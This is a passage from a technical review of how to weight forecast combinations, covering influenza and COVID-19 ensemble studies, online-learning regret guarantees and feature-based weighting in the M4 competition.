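Adding two parameters per target thus improved forecasts by about twice as much as using the best division of the weights instead of the worst, although the two studies used different scoring rules and Wattanachit and colleagues tested only short-term targets. However, the recalibrated forecasts were consistently too low in the test seasons, whereas the wider distributions were more likely to include an extreme season. Wattanachit and colleagues add that methods of intermediate flexibility also did best in two earlier comparisons, one of weather forecasts and one of influenza weights computed from features of each forecast.

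### The live test in 2017/18

The Network had decided in advance to submit whichever scheme did best in the cross-validation, so it entered the 2017/18 challenge with separate weights for the two types of target, which it kept fixed all season. The season was a hard test because all the models rely to some extent on the future resembling the past. National flu activity matched the two highest peaks since 1997, and in some regions the peak was more than 20% above any on record.

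The Network's forecast scored 0.337, down from 0.406 in cross-validation, but it beat all 21 of its component models. Reich and colleagues compared it with the CDC's average and the best earlier model from each of the four groups. It was the only one of these six forecasts that never came last in any of the 77 combinations of target and region.

The CDC's equal-weight average scored 0.321, so the Network gave about 5% more probability to what happened. The two combinations used different models, so the Network could have scored higher because of its models rather than its weights. The CDC took the arithmetic mean of all submitted distributions for each target and location, as *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* describes. In 2017/18 it had 28 models, more than two thirds of which had no counterpart in the Network.

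A fairer comparison is with an equal-weight average of the Network's own 21 models. Reich and colleagues report that fitted weights also beat this average in the live season, but they do not give the average's score. The CDC found the results convincing enough to adopt the Network's method as its main forecast for 2018/19.

### The human forecasts that came first

The Network came second among the 29 entries in 2017/18. The winner was an ensemble of human forecasts from Epicast, a website run by the Delphi group. This ensemble was not among the Network's 21 models, although Delphi had contributed nine of them.

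Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017) describe Epicast in *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*. Volunteers see this season's curve so far and the curves of past seasons, then draw how they expect this season's to continue. For each target, Epicast reads a value off every volunteer's curve, takes the median, and builds a probability distribution around it whose width depends on how much the volunteers disagree. The crowd was small, averaging 16 people a week in 2014/15 and 12 in 2015/16, and ranged from public health experts to laypeople.

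In those two seasons, Epicast's log scores on short-term targets were at least as good as those of the Delphi group's statistical systems. The statistical systems nearly always did better on season-wide targets. Farrow and colleagues also tried giving more weight to volunteers with better records, but the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

Adding Epicast to the Network could only have helped the Network's score in 2017/18. An equal mix of two forecasts scores at least as well as the geometric mean of their separate scores, because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. Epicast scored higher than the Network's 0.337, so an equal mix of the two would have scored at least 0.337.

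Whether the mix would have beaten Epicast alone depends on how often Epicast and the models did well in different weeks. Suppose one source gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.5 in the first week and 0.2 in the second, while the other gives 0.2 and then 0.5. Each has a forecast score of 0.32, but their average gives 0.35 in both weeks, which is 11% higher. If both had given 0.32 in both weeks, combining them would have gained nothing. The volunteers could draw on news reports that the models did not use, which favours combining the two. But the volunteers also saw the curves of past seasons, and by 2017 some of them saw a range from a statistical model, so their errors may have resembled the models' errors.

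Epicast's record suggests giving it more weight for short-term targets than for season-wide ones. The Network's winning scheme already weighted these two groups of targets separately, so including Epicast would have added only two free weights. These would have been harder to estimate than the models' weights, because Epicast had forecasts from at most three earlier seasons, compared with seven for the models. A model can produce forecasts for past seasons, but volunteers would already know how those seasons turned out.

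The best weight may also differ in other situations. Spice (2018), in *CDC Says Carnegie Mellon's Flu Forecasts Once Again Most Accurate*, reports that in 2017/18 the crowd made the most accurate regional forecasts, while Delphi's machine-learning system was most accurate for individual states and for hospital admissions. One season is too little evidence to show that this pattern would last.

Later work on COVID-19 gives mixed support for combining human and model forecasts. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* found that a crowd did about as well overall as the official European combination of models. *Chimeric forecasting* found that, across six surveys, combining the two sometimes beat combining models alone.

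### Why the best single model got no weight

Delphi-Stat was the most accurate of the Network's 21 models over the training seasons, but it received a weight of zero in every fitted scheme. It was a weighted combination of other Delphi models, so the Network could get nearly the same forecast by weighting those models directly. This also let the Network choose their proportions to suit the models from the other three groups.

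A weight measures what a model adds when all the others are available. If the Network had included two identical copies of a good model, it could have split the weight between them or given it all to one, and the combined forecast would have been the same, so either copy's weight would be a poor guide to its accuracy.

A poor model can also earn a substantial weight. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, on the Delphi group's own methods, points out that many models give too little probability to some outcomes that do occur, but not all to the same ones. One model can therefore make up for what another misses. Some groups gave the Network rough, unsmoothed models for this purpose, even though these might do badly on their own. Reich and colleagues add that a model with a small weight can still make a large difference to the combination.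 Under the log score, for example, a model with a weight of 0.02 can matter a lot if it gives an outcome a probability of 0.5 when every other model gives it almost none, because it raises the combined probability to 0.01.

### How stable the weights are

Weights can also change when new data arrive. Accuracy varied so much between seasons that ten of the Network's models did better in at least one season than the model with the best overall average. When Reich and colleagues refitted the weights with 2017/18 included, models that had done especially badly that season lost the most weight. Three models joined the six that had counted for season-wide targets, and one joined the eight that had counted for short-term targets. Weights refitted during a season using only that season's data change much more.

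A study of a single hospital seems at first to show far greater instability. Novaes de Amorim, Deardon and Saini (2021), in *A stacked ensemble method for forecasting influenza-like illness visit volumes*, forecast weekly visits to the emergency department of a children's hospital in Calgary. They combined an ARIMA model, a linear regression, a random forest and an empirical Bayes model, which stretches and shifts the curves of past seasons to fit the current one. For each of seven seasons, they fitted convex weights on the other six by minimising squared error, separately for forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

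In their published table, the random forest's weight for one-week-ahead forecasts ranges from 0.15 to 0.64 between seasons. The numbers are probably in the wrong cells, because any two of these sets of weights share five of their six training seasons and should not differ so much. Read along the rows, the forest's 28 weights form seven groups of four with a similar pattern: 0.16, 0.28, 0.49 and 0.64, then 0.15, 0.23, 0.39 and 0.56, and so on. The other three models' weights fall into matching groups. The weights seem to have been listed season by season, with four horizons for each, and then entered into a table laid out horizon by horizon. Rearranging them on that assumption gives the following averages over the seven seasons.

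| Weeks ahead | Empirical Bayes | ARIMA | Linear regression | Random forest | Forest's range between seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.11–0.25 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.22–0.28 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.34–0.50 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.44–0.68 |

On this reading, the weights are fairly stable between seasons but depend strongly on how far ahead the forecast is. The models' accuracy fits this pattern. One week ahead, the forest's log score was slightly better than the empirical Bayes model's (1.22 against 1.27, where lower is better). Four weeks ahead, the gap was much larger (1.41 against 1.86).

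The hospital's forecasters therefore had good reason to use separate weights for each horizon, and with four models this required only three free weights per horizon. The gain over equal weights was still modest. One week ahead, the fitted weights had a log score of 1.07, against 1.10 for equal weights. The two tied at 1.29 two weeks ahead, and the fitted weights did better by 0.04 at three weeks and 0.06 at four. At both of those longer horizons, the random forest alone had a better log score than either combination, possibly because Novaes de Amorim and colleagues had chosen the weights to minimise squared error rather than to improve the log score.

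## COVID-19 and influenza admissions: refitting the weights every week

The FluSight Network fitted its weights to past winters and kept them fixed for a whole season. COVID-19 forecasters had no past winters to learn from, and a model that did well one month often did badly the next. They could instead let the weights depend on the recent past, basing each source's weight on its accuracy over the last few weeks. This doesn't require knowing why a source has become more accurate. But a few weeks provide little data, and the weights respond to a change only after it has happened.

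*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tried refitting the weights on its teams' forecasts every week. The hub combined weekly forecasts from many teams, and the CDC based its official forecasts on the result. From April 2020 the teams forecast weekly deaths in each state and territory one to four weeks ahead, and from July they also forecast weekly cases.

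### From recent errors to weights

The teams submitted quantiles. A 0.9 quantile of 500 deaths means that the team thinks there is a 90% chance of 500 deaths or fewer. The hub scored these forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which averages a penalty over all the quantiles. If a team's quantile at level $\tau$ is $q$ and the outcome is $y$, the penalty is

$$2(1-\tau)(q-y)\ \text{ if } y \le q, \qquad 2\tau(y-q)\ \text{ if } y > q .$$

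Lower scores are better. At the median, the penalty is the absolute error. At the 0.975 quantile, the penalty is 1.95 for each death above the forecast and 0.05 for each death below it.

Some teams skipped weeks or states, so the hub compared each pair of models only on the forecasts they had in common. It then scaled the results so that a baseline model, which projects the latest figure forward, had a relative error of 1. Write $r_m$ for model $m$'s relative error over the past 12 weeks. The model's weight is

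$$w_m = \frac{\exp(-\theta\, r_m)}{\sum_k \exp(-\theta\, r_k)} .$$

The parameter $\theta \ge 0$ controls how strongly the weights respond to differences in accuracy. Suppose one model has a relative error of 0.8 and another 1.2. With $\theta = 0$, each gets half the weight. With $\theta = 2$, the weights are about 0.69 and 0.31, and with $\theta = 5$ they are about 0.88 and 0.12.

Each week the hub tried a range of values for $\theta$, calculated how the combined forecast would have scored over the past 12 weeks with each, and kept the value that scored best. With ten models, this means fitting one number instead of nine free weights, which makes overfitting less likely. Luck still affects the weights because a model's relative error over 12 weeks is only an estimate of its skill.

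In January 2022 the hub also capped each model's weight at 0.3, by rejecting any $\theta$ that would give a model more. If one of ten models has a relative error of 0.6 and the other nine have 1.0, a $\theta$ of 10 would give the best model 86% of the weight. The cap limits $\theta$ to about 3.4. Since a lower $\theta$ brings all the weights closer together, the cap is a form of shrinkage towards equal weights.

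The hub combined the forecasts one quantile at a time, using either a weighted mean or a weighted median. The weighted median is the lowest forecast at which the weights, added up from the smallest forecast, reach at least half the total. If three models forecast 100, 120 and 900 deaths with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the weighted mean is 348 and the weighted median is 120.

### What online learning guarantees

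The hub's formula closely resembles the exponentially weighted average, a standard method in online learning, where forecasts are made in rounds and the weights are updated after each outcome. This method gives each source a weight proportional to $\exp(-\eta L_m)$, where $L_m$ is the source's total loss so far and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The hub used the average loss over 12 weeks instead of the total since the beginning, so its $\theta$ of 5 corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.4 per week.

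The method comes with a guarantee about its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single source. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, give a general proof. With $N$ sources, $T$ rounds and a convex loss between 0 and 1 in each round,

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}, \qquad\text{which is}\qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln N}\ \text{ at the best } \eta .$$

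The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, no matter how the sources' accuracy changes. Because the limit grows only with the square root of $T$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. With ten sources and weekly rounds, this average is at most 0.15 after one year and 0.05 after ten years.

For squared errors the guarantee is much stronger. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) limits total regret to $\ln N/\eta$ for a class of losses that includes them, however many rounds there are. For the Brier score of a yes-or-no question, the learning rate $\eta$ can be as high as one half, which makes the limit $2\ln N$. With ten sources the limit is 4.6, an average of 0.01 per question over 460 questions.

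The guarantee compares the method only with the best single source. The plain average is often better than any single source, so the method may still do worse than equal weights. Devaine and colleagues analyse a variant that replaces each source's loss with a measure of how the combined loss would change if that source had more weight. The variant's guarantee covers every fixed set of convex weights, including equal weights, but the regret it allows can still be larger than any possible gain from weighting.

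The basic guarantee also does not ensure that the weights will keep up when the best source changes, because it compares the method with one source for the whole period. A method called fixed share moves some weight between sources in every round, and its guarantee compares it with sequences of sources that switch a limited number of times. The limit on regret rises with each switch allowed. With ten sources over 52 weeks, allowing four switches raises the limit on average regret from 0.15 to 0.50 per week, which is half the largest possible loss.

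The hub's own procedure has no such guarantee, because it discards everything older than 12 weeks and chooses $\theta$ by past performance. Devaine and colleagues also chose their learning rate by past performance, because the rates that theory recommends worked poorly on their electricity data. They point out that this choice has no theoretical guarantee.

### Sources that forecast only some cases

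Many sources don't forecast in every round. Researchers in online learning call them specialists or sleeping experts, and measure regret against each one only over the rounds in which it made a forecast (see the textbook *Online Learning*, 2019). After each round, the specialist method multiplies the weight of every source that made a forecast by $\exp(-\eta \times \text{loss})$. It then rescales these weights so that their total is the same as before the update, and leaves the other sources' weights unchanged.

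For example, suppose three sources each have a weight of one third, the learning rate is 2 and the third source submits no forecast. If the first has a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 0.5, their weights become 0.49 and 0.18. The third source's weight stays at one third, so missing a difficult week neither raises nor lowers it.

Specialists can also make the weights depend on the situation. A forecaster can enter the same model twice, once as a specialist for rising epidemics and once for falling ones, and each copy gets its own weight. The limit on regret can depend on the number of rounds in which a specialist was active, and *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) describes a limit proportional to the square root of that number as the natural goal. Under such a limit, a specialist active in a quarter as many rounds has twice the possible regret per round.

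Devaine and colleagues tested these methods on electricity consumption in Slovakia, with 35 forecasters and 1,095 days. The equal-weight average of the active forecasters had a typical error of 31.1 megawatts, and the best fixed convex weights, chosen in hindsight, reduced it to 29.2. The variant benchmarked against fixed weights had an error about 3% lower still when its learning rate was also chosen in hindsight, and it kept most of the advantage when the rate was chosen from past days. Continual reweighting can work well with three years of daily outcomes.

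Choosing the best weights separately for each of the 74 combinations of active forecasters would have reduced the error to 24.5. But these weights were fitted and scored on the same days, and each combination occurred on only 15 days on average, so much of the apparent gain is probably overfitting.

### COVID-19 deaths and cases

Ray and colleagues tried many versions of the weights on forecasts up to April 2021, then stopped changing their methods and tested them on forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The weighted versions used the ten models with the lowest relative error over the previous 12 weeks. They beat the equal-weight versions for both cases and deaths on the earlier forecasts, but only for deaths on the later ones. For cases in the later period, the weighted median's average WIS was about 2,400 worse than the equal-weight median's.

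Several models forecast deaths consistently well, so past accuracy was a good guide to future accuracy, and the weighted median beat the equal-weight median in nearly every week. Reported cases give early warning of deaths, and the best models used them to anticipate changes in the trend. Cases have no comparable early signal, and the models with the best recent record for cases had often just extended the current trend.

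This made the weights most misleading around the peaks. In July 2021 a single model, Karlen-pypm, predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave and had by far the lowest relative error. It then predicted continued growth as the wave began to recede, and a few weeks later its relative error was the highest. The weighted forecast gave it more weight just as its accuracy fell. The same happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

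Part of the delay is unavoidable, because nobody can score a four-week-ahead forecast until four weeks later. A shorter window would react sooner but contain fewer scored forecasts. In the development period, windows of 8 to 12 weeks seemed slightly better than 4 weeks or the full history, though Ray and colleagues found no strong pattern. They also calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight. These were only weakly correlated from one week to the next, so last week's best weights, even if known exactly, would have been a poor guide to this week's.

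After the Delta failure, the researchers chose the cap of 0.3 by testing caps on past forecasts. A cap of 0.2 or 0.3 greatly improved the case forecasts, mostly near the peaks. A cap of 0.3 made little difference to the death forecasts, where the weights were rarely so unequal. A cap of 0.1, which gives all ten models the same weight, was too strict for both cases and deaths. Since the researchers chose the cap after seeing the failures it was meant to prevent, these results probably overstate how much it would help in a new wave.

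Fitting separate weights for each forecast horizon did not help much either. It slightly improved forecasts one and two weeks ahead but made those three and four weeks ahead slightly worse. With a four-week window, only one week of four-week-ahead forecasts has a known outcome, so the longer horizons gain the most from sharing weights across horizons. Fitting separate weights for each quantile made the forecasts worse.

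In Europe, the weighted versions did worse than the equal-weight median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so the ten selected models left some countries with very few forecasts. When a selected model was missing, the method split its weight among the others in proportion to their weights. Ray and colleagues suggest using all the models, or fitting weights separately for groups of countries covered by the same models.

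Using the median was the more reliable improvement. The equal-weight mean occasionally failed badly because of one team's extreme forecast, and the hub switched to the median in July 2020. The hub began weighting forecasts of deaths in November 2021.

### Three influenza seasons

The CDC tested the same formula on hospital admissions for influenza. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, reweighted the forecasts that about 30 teams had submitted in each of three seasons. They compared weighted medians and weighted means, each with a training window of two, four or six weeks and a cap of 0.3. The table shows the WIS of the national forecasts relative to the equal-weight median, which the CDC used at the time, so numbers below 1 are better. The last column is a simple average of the three seasons.

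| Method and window | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.37 |
| Weighted mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 1.80 |
| Weighted mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.85 |
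| Best method, chosen afterwards | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Every season, at least one weighted method beat the equal-weight median, and the best method's error was 11% lower on average. But a different method was best each season, and nobody could have known which one in advance. If the CDC had used each season's best method in the following season, it would have done worse than the equal-weight median both times. The four-week median narrowly beat the six-week median in 2022–23, but would have been 11% worse than the equal-weight median in 2023–24. The six-week median was best in 2023–24, but would have been 8% worse than the equal-weight median in 2024–25.

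Picking the best of six methods after the fact makes weighting look useful even if it isn't. The nine results for weighted medians average 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If six methods were all as good as the equal-weight median in the long run, but their results varied independently by that much, the best of the six would score about 0.90 in a typical season, close to the winners' actual average of 0.89. The real methods share the same models and their results are correlated, so luck would produce a somewhat smaller gain, but it could still account for much of the winners' 11% gain.

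The 2024–25 result may also be partly due to using a mean instead of a median. The winner, a weighted mean, beat the equal-weight median by 20%, but the weighted median with the same two-week window beat it by only 9%. Frutos and colleagues do not report an equal-weight mean for comparison.

The weighted means also had by far the worst results. In 2022–23, all three did worse than the baseline model, which had a relative error of 1.43. A likely reason is that an extreme forecast moves a mean much more than a median, as in the example with forecasts of 100, 120 and 900. A cap of 0.3 does not prevent this, because an extreme forecast can still get up to 30% of the total weight.

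The results for states and territories were better. The two-week weighted median and the two-week weighted mean both beat the equal-weight median in all three seasons, and the weighted median's relative errors were 0.87, 0.97 and 0.96. There was more data for fitting the weights, because states provide many outcomes each week while the country as a whole provides one. However, these are two of six methods over three seasons, and outbreaks in different states tend to rise and fall together.

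Frutos and colleagues still lean towards the equal-weight median, because no weighted method was consistently better across seasons and at both national and state level. The participating models also change every year, so the weights have to be learned again each autumn, and the forecasts from the first weeks of the season serve only as training data. Frutos and colleagues suggest trying methods that start with equal weights and adjust them gradually. Australia's COVID-19 forecasters also gave each team equal weight, partly because they worried that a poor forecast could lead to a poor decision, according to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*.

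Ray and colleagues considered it more promising to make the weights depend on conditions such as the recent trend in cases. A model that does well when cases are rising would then gain weight at the start of each wave, before its forecasts for that wave could be scored. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, tested a method of this kind that uses how fast the disease is currently spreading. It was the best of six combinations on 324 simulated outbreaks, with the plain median close behind, but on real COVID-19 data the median did best. Simulated outbreaks follow consistent rules, so a relationship between the conditions and the models' accuracy is more likely to hold from one outbreak to the next. Another such method, in *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting*,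 had a mean absolute error 12% lower than equal weights on average across diseases.

### Combining the hub's models with people

In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues added people's forecasts to those of the hub's models. They ran six monthly surveys from January to June 2021 on the forecasting websites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. People forecast weekly national COVID-19 cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead, 12 outcomes in total. The study collected forecasts from 391 people and 46 models and treated each person as a separate source.

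For each survey, the researchers searched for the convex weights that would have given the lowest average WIS on the earlier surveys. By the sixth survey there were at most ten past outcomes, far fewer than the people and models that could receive a weight. The researchers did not shrink the weights or limit them in any other way.

Missing forecasts made the problem harder. The average person missed 71% of the forecasts by the hub's deadline, compared with 34% for the average model. The researchers tried both keeping only sources with a complete record and filling the gaps with estimates based on other sources' forecasts of the same outcome. They tested five ways of making these estimates and two rules for which sources to include. Filling gaps this way makes a source resemble the others, so it has some of the effect of shrinkage. The specialist method would have let people skip questions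 without requiring estimates of their missing forecasts.

For cases, adding human forecasts to the models generally improved accuracy. The best version lowered the average WIS by 8,624 cases, but picking the best of so many versions overstates the gain, as in the influenza study. An equal-weight combination of human and model sources with complete records lowered it by about 2,800 compared with an equal-weight combination of models. This is better evidence for including people because it used no fitted weights or estimated forecasts. For deaths, adding human forecasts made little difference or made the forecasts worse.

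Fitted weights had no consistent advantage over equal weights. For cases, the two performed about equally well under one rule for handling missing forecasts. Under the other rule, fitted weights improved the human-only and model-only combinations but made the mixed combination worse. The study had only six surveys, all from a period when cases and deaths were mostly falling, so it could not determine whether fitted weights are better than equal weights. Its authors describe the work as exploratory.

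*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* cites a study in Germany and Poland that also found a difference between cases and deaths. A human crowd beat the combined models on cases but did worse on deaths. This suggests giving people more weight for cases, where the models' recent records were least useful to the hub. McAndrew and colleagues propose another approach, in which people forecast cases and their answers are fed into the models that forecast deaths.

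## The M4 competition: computing weights from the features of each series

Weights based on recent errors lag behind changes in accuracy. Weights computed from features known in advance avoid this delay, but fitting a function flexible enough to compute them requires many past cases.

In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed the mixture of experts, which has several neural networks (the experts) and a further one, the gating network, that sets their weights for each input. The gating network computes a score $s_m(x)$ for expert $m$ from the features $x$ of the case, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into convex weights:

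$$w_m(x) = \frac{\exp(s_m(x))}{\sum_k \exp(s_k(x))} .$$

The COVID-19 hub's formula has the same form, but its scores came from recent errors. Suppose one forecasting method extends trends and another repeats the last value. The second always has a score of 0, and the first has a score of twice the trend's strength, minus 1, with strength measured from 0 to 1. With just these two fitted numbers, 2 and −1, the formula can produce weights for any series. The trend method gets a weight of 0.69 for a series with a trend strength of 0.9, and 0.31 for a series with a strength of 0.1.

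In the original design, the experts and the gating network are trained together. If $e_m$ is expert $m$'s error, training minimises $-\log \sum_m w_m \exp(-e_m^2/2)$. Each expert learns from a case in proportion to its share of that sum, much as the FluSight Network's search credited each model with a share of the combined probability. If two experts have equal weights and errors of 0.5 and 2 on a case, the first has 87% of the sum, so it learns more from the case and the gating network raises its score for similar inputs. Over time, this makes the experts specialise. When the forecasts come from people or from finished models, only the gating function can be trained.

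### How FFORMA computes its weights

In *FFORMA* (2020), Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues fit such a function to a large collection of time series at once. Their method, feature-based forecast model averaging, came second in the M4 competition, which Spyros Makridakis organised. M4 had 100,000 series, from yearly to hourly. The competition attracted 248 contestants from 46 countries, and 49 teams submitted valid forecasts, according to *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022).

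*M4 methodology* (Montero-Manso, 2018) uses a pool of nine standard methods that software can fit automatically to each series. Three are very simple: repeating the last value, repeating the last value from the same season, and extending the average past change. The others are ARIMA, exponential smoothing, the theta method, a small neural network and two methods designed for seasonal series.

The software then computes 42 features of each series, such as its length, how strongly each value resembles the previous one, and how often the series crosses its median. Another feature is the strength of the trend, $1 - \operatorname{Var}(r)/\operatorname{Var}(z)$, where $z$ is the series with its seasonal pattern removed and $r$ is $z$ with the trend also removed. If $\operatorname{Var}(z)$ is 10 and $\operatorname{Var}(r)$ is 2, the strength is 0.8.

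To learn which methods suit which features, Montero-Manso used software that held back the end of each series, fitted the nine methods to the rest, and measured their errors on the part held back. Each series became one training case with 42 features and nine errors.

Boosted trees turn the features into scores. A tree sorts the series into groups through a sequence of yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether the trend strength exceeds 0.6, and adds a constant to a method's score for every series in a group. Each round adds new trees to correct the scores from earlier rounds. The softmax then converts the nine scores into weights. If $E_{mj}$ is the error of method $m$ on series $j$, with features $x_j$, training minimises

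$$\sum_j \sum_m w_m(x_j)\,E_{mj} .$$

For a single series, the slope of this loss with respect to method $m$'s score is $w_m\,(E_{mj} - \bar E_j)$, where $\bar E_j$ is the methods' weighted average error. Training therefore raises the scores of methods with below-average errors and lowers the others. Suppose three methods have errors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and all start with scores of zero, which gives them equal weights. Changing the scores to 0.5, 0 and −0.5 gives weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 and reduces the loss from 1.00 to 0.94.

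This loss is the weighted average of the methods' separate errors, not the error of the combined forecast, so it does not fall when the methods' errors cancel. Applied to the squared errors of the human and the model in the first section, with variances of 4 and 9, it would be lowest with all the weight on the human, although the best weight for the human was 0.77. With enough training, FFORMA would likewise give almost all the weight to whichever method did best on similar series, but limits on training keep the weights spread out. Like inverse-variance weights, this loss has the advantage of not requiring correlation estimates.

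Montero-Manso chose the training limits by ten-fold cross-validation, preferring settings that were slightly less accurate in that test but less prone to overfitting. Even so, the final version used 94 rounds of trees up to 14 splits deep. A tree of that depth can sort the series into as many as 16,384 groups, with an average of about six series in each.

For the competition, the nine methods forecast each full series, and the trained function computed one set of weights for that series to use at every horizon. For prediction intervals (the ranges likely to contain the outcome), the entry instead fitted a separate set of weights for each of the 48 possible horizons and used each set for all series.

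### Results on the 100,000 series

M4 ranked entries by their overall weighted average (OWA). *Optimizing accuracy and diversity* (2023) describes the OWA as a combination of two error measures that don't depend on a series' units. One uses percentage errors, and the other, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), compares errors with those of a naive forecast. The OWA divides an entry's total on each measure by a simple benchmark's total, then averages the two ratios. An entry with ratios of 0.9 and 0.8 has an OWA of 0.85, so its errors are about 15% smaller than the benchmark's.

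FFORMA scored 0.838, 2% worse than the winner's 0.821. The score of the equal-weight average of FFORMA's nine methods is less certain. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* lists it as 1.040, which would put FFORMA's error 19% below the average's, but also reports that FFORMA's error was 14% lower, which would imply a score of about 0.974 for the average. With either score, the average did about as well as the benchmark, and FFORMA did much better.

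The gap is large partly because the equal-weight average gives a third of its weight to the three simplest methods in the pool, which are weak and suit few series. Averages of better-chosen methods did well in M4. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination ranked third on the yearly series, and that the median of four simple methods came sixth overall.

*FFORMPP* (2019) used the features of each series to predict the error of each of 12 methods, then took either the forecast of the method with the lowest predicted error or the median forecast of several promising methods. The table shows the MASE on the M4 data (lower is better).

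| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 winner | 2.98 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 2.36 | 3.45 | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| FFORMA | 3.06 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 2.11 | 3.34 | 0.81 | 1.54 |
| Single method with lowest predicted error | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.05 | 2.53 | 4.26 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| Median of the best two | 3.25 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 2.38 | 4.18 | 1.09 | 1.67 |
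| Median of the best four | 3.07 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 2.46 | 3.62 | 0.96 | 1.57 |
| Median of the best eight | 3.06 | 1.16 | 0.92 | 2.54 | 3.30 | 1.11 | 1.57 |

The median of four methods had an error 10% lower than relying on one. Features evidently don't predict the best method well enough to justify giving it all the weight. The median of eight methods did as well overall as the median of four, and both came within 2% of FFORMA. Much of FFORMA's advantage over the plain average may therefore come from avoiding bad methods, with finer differences in weight adding little. However, the two systems used different pools of methods, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

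The winner, Slawek Smyl, combined exponential smoothing with neural networks and trained some of the networks as specialists. Each specialist began with a random subset of the series. After each round of training, all the specialists forecast every series, and Smyl assigned each series to the few that had forecast it best. Those few trained on it in the next round, and the final forecast for each series was the average of the forecasts from its assigned networks. The networks specialised, as in a mixture of experts, but the assignment depended on how well each network had forecast the series instead of on the series' features. A new series would have no record of earlier forecasts to use for this assignment, whereas FFORMA can compute weights for it immediately from its features.

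Wang and colleagues point out that the top three entries all learned from the whole collection of series instead of one series at a time. This differs greatly from the surveys of economists, where past quarters of the same variable were the only data for fitting the weights.

### Other features and later tests

The idea of setting weights from features is older than M4. Wang and colleagues cite a 1992 system by Collopy and Armstrong that combined four statistical methods using 99 rules and 18 features. Its designers wrote the rules themselves, so the system did not need to learn them from thousands of series.

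Features can describe the forecasts instead of the series. *Forecast with Forecasts* (2020) replaced FFORMA's 42 features with 56 measures of how much the nine methods' forecasts differed from one another. On M4 this version was slightly, but not significantly, more accurate than FFORMA. Using both sets of features was significantly better than using either alone. Disagreement is a convenient feature for combining human and model forecasts because it can be measured even when a question has no past data.

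Papers from 2025 extend the approach to newer models. *Breaking Silos* (2025) computes the weights for a group of neural forecasting models from 24 features of each input, which worked as well as a set of 165. The weights were also plausible, since a model designed for series whose behaviour shifts over time received more weight when the input was less stable. Dudek (2025), in *Combining Forecasts using Meta-Learning*, found that learned combinations beat simple averaging on series with complex seasonal patterns. The learners ranged from linear regression to neural networks. *FoodRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to update the weights for forecasts of food donations, with features of the series as inputs and forecast accuracy as the reward.

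*Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes how quickly the number of weights can grow when they differ for each series, time step and quantile. Five models, 100 series, 12 steps and nine quantiles would require 54,000 weights. Sharing weights across series or steps reduces the number, as does computing them all from one function.

Computing weights from features has worked less well outside large collections of series. In SAGE's tournament, a plain average of two models slightly beat feature-based model averaging, and Béchade and colleagues' weights did worse than the plain median on real COVID-19 data.

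### Influenza with 14 training seasons

Ray and Reich (2018), in *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles*, tested feature-based weights on much less data. They forecast FluSight's three season-wide targets for its 11 regions, training on the 14 seasons from 1997/98 to 2010/11 and testing on the next five. They made the test forecasts only once to avoid tuning their methods to the test seasons.

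They combined three models. The first gave the distribution of outcomes in past seasons, so its forecast never changed during a season. The second used past weeks that resembled recent ones, and the third was a seasonal ARIMA model. Early in some seasons the ARIMA model was much worse than the other two, but it improved as data accumulated, so they let the weights depend on the week.

The weights came from boosted trees and a softmax, as in FFORMA, but the loss was different. Ray and Reich minimised

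$$-\sum_t \log \sum_m w_m(x_t)\, f_m(y_t) ,$$

where $f_m(y_t)$ is the probability that model $m$ gave to the outcome. This is the log score of the combined forecast itself, so it rewards a model for covering outcomes that the others miss.

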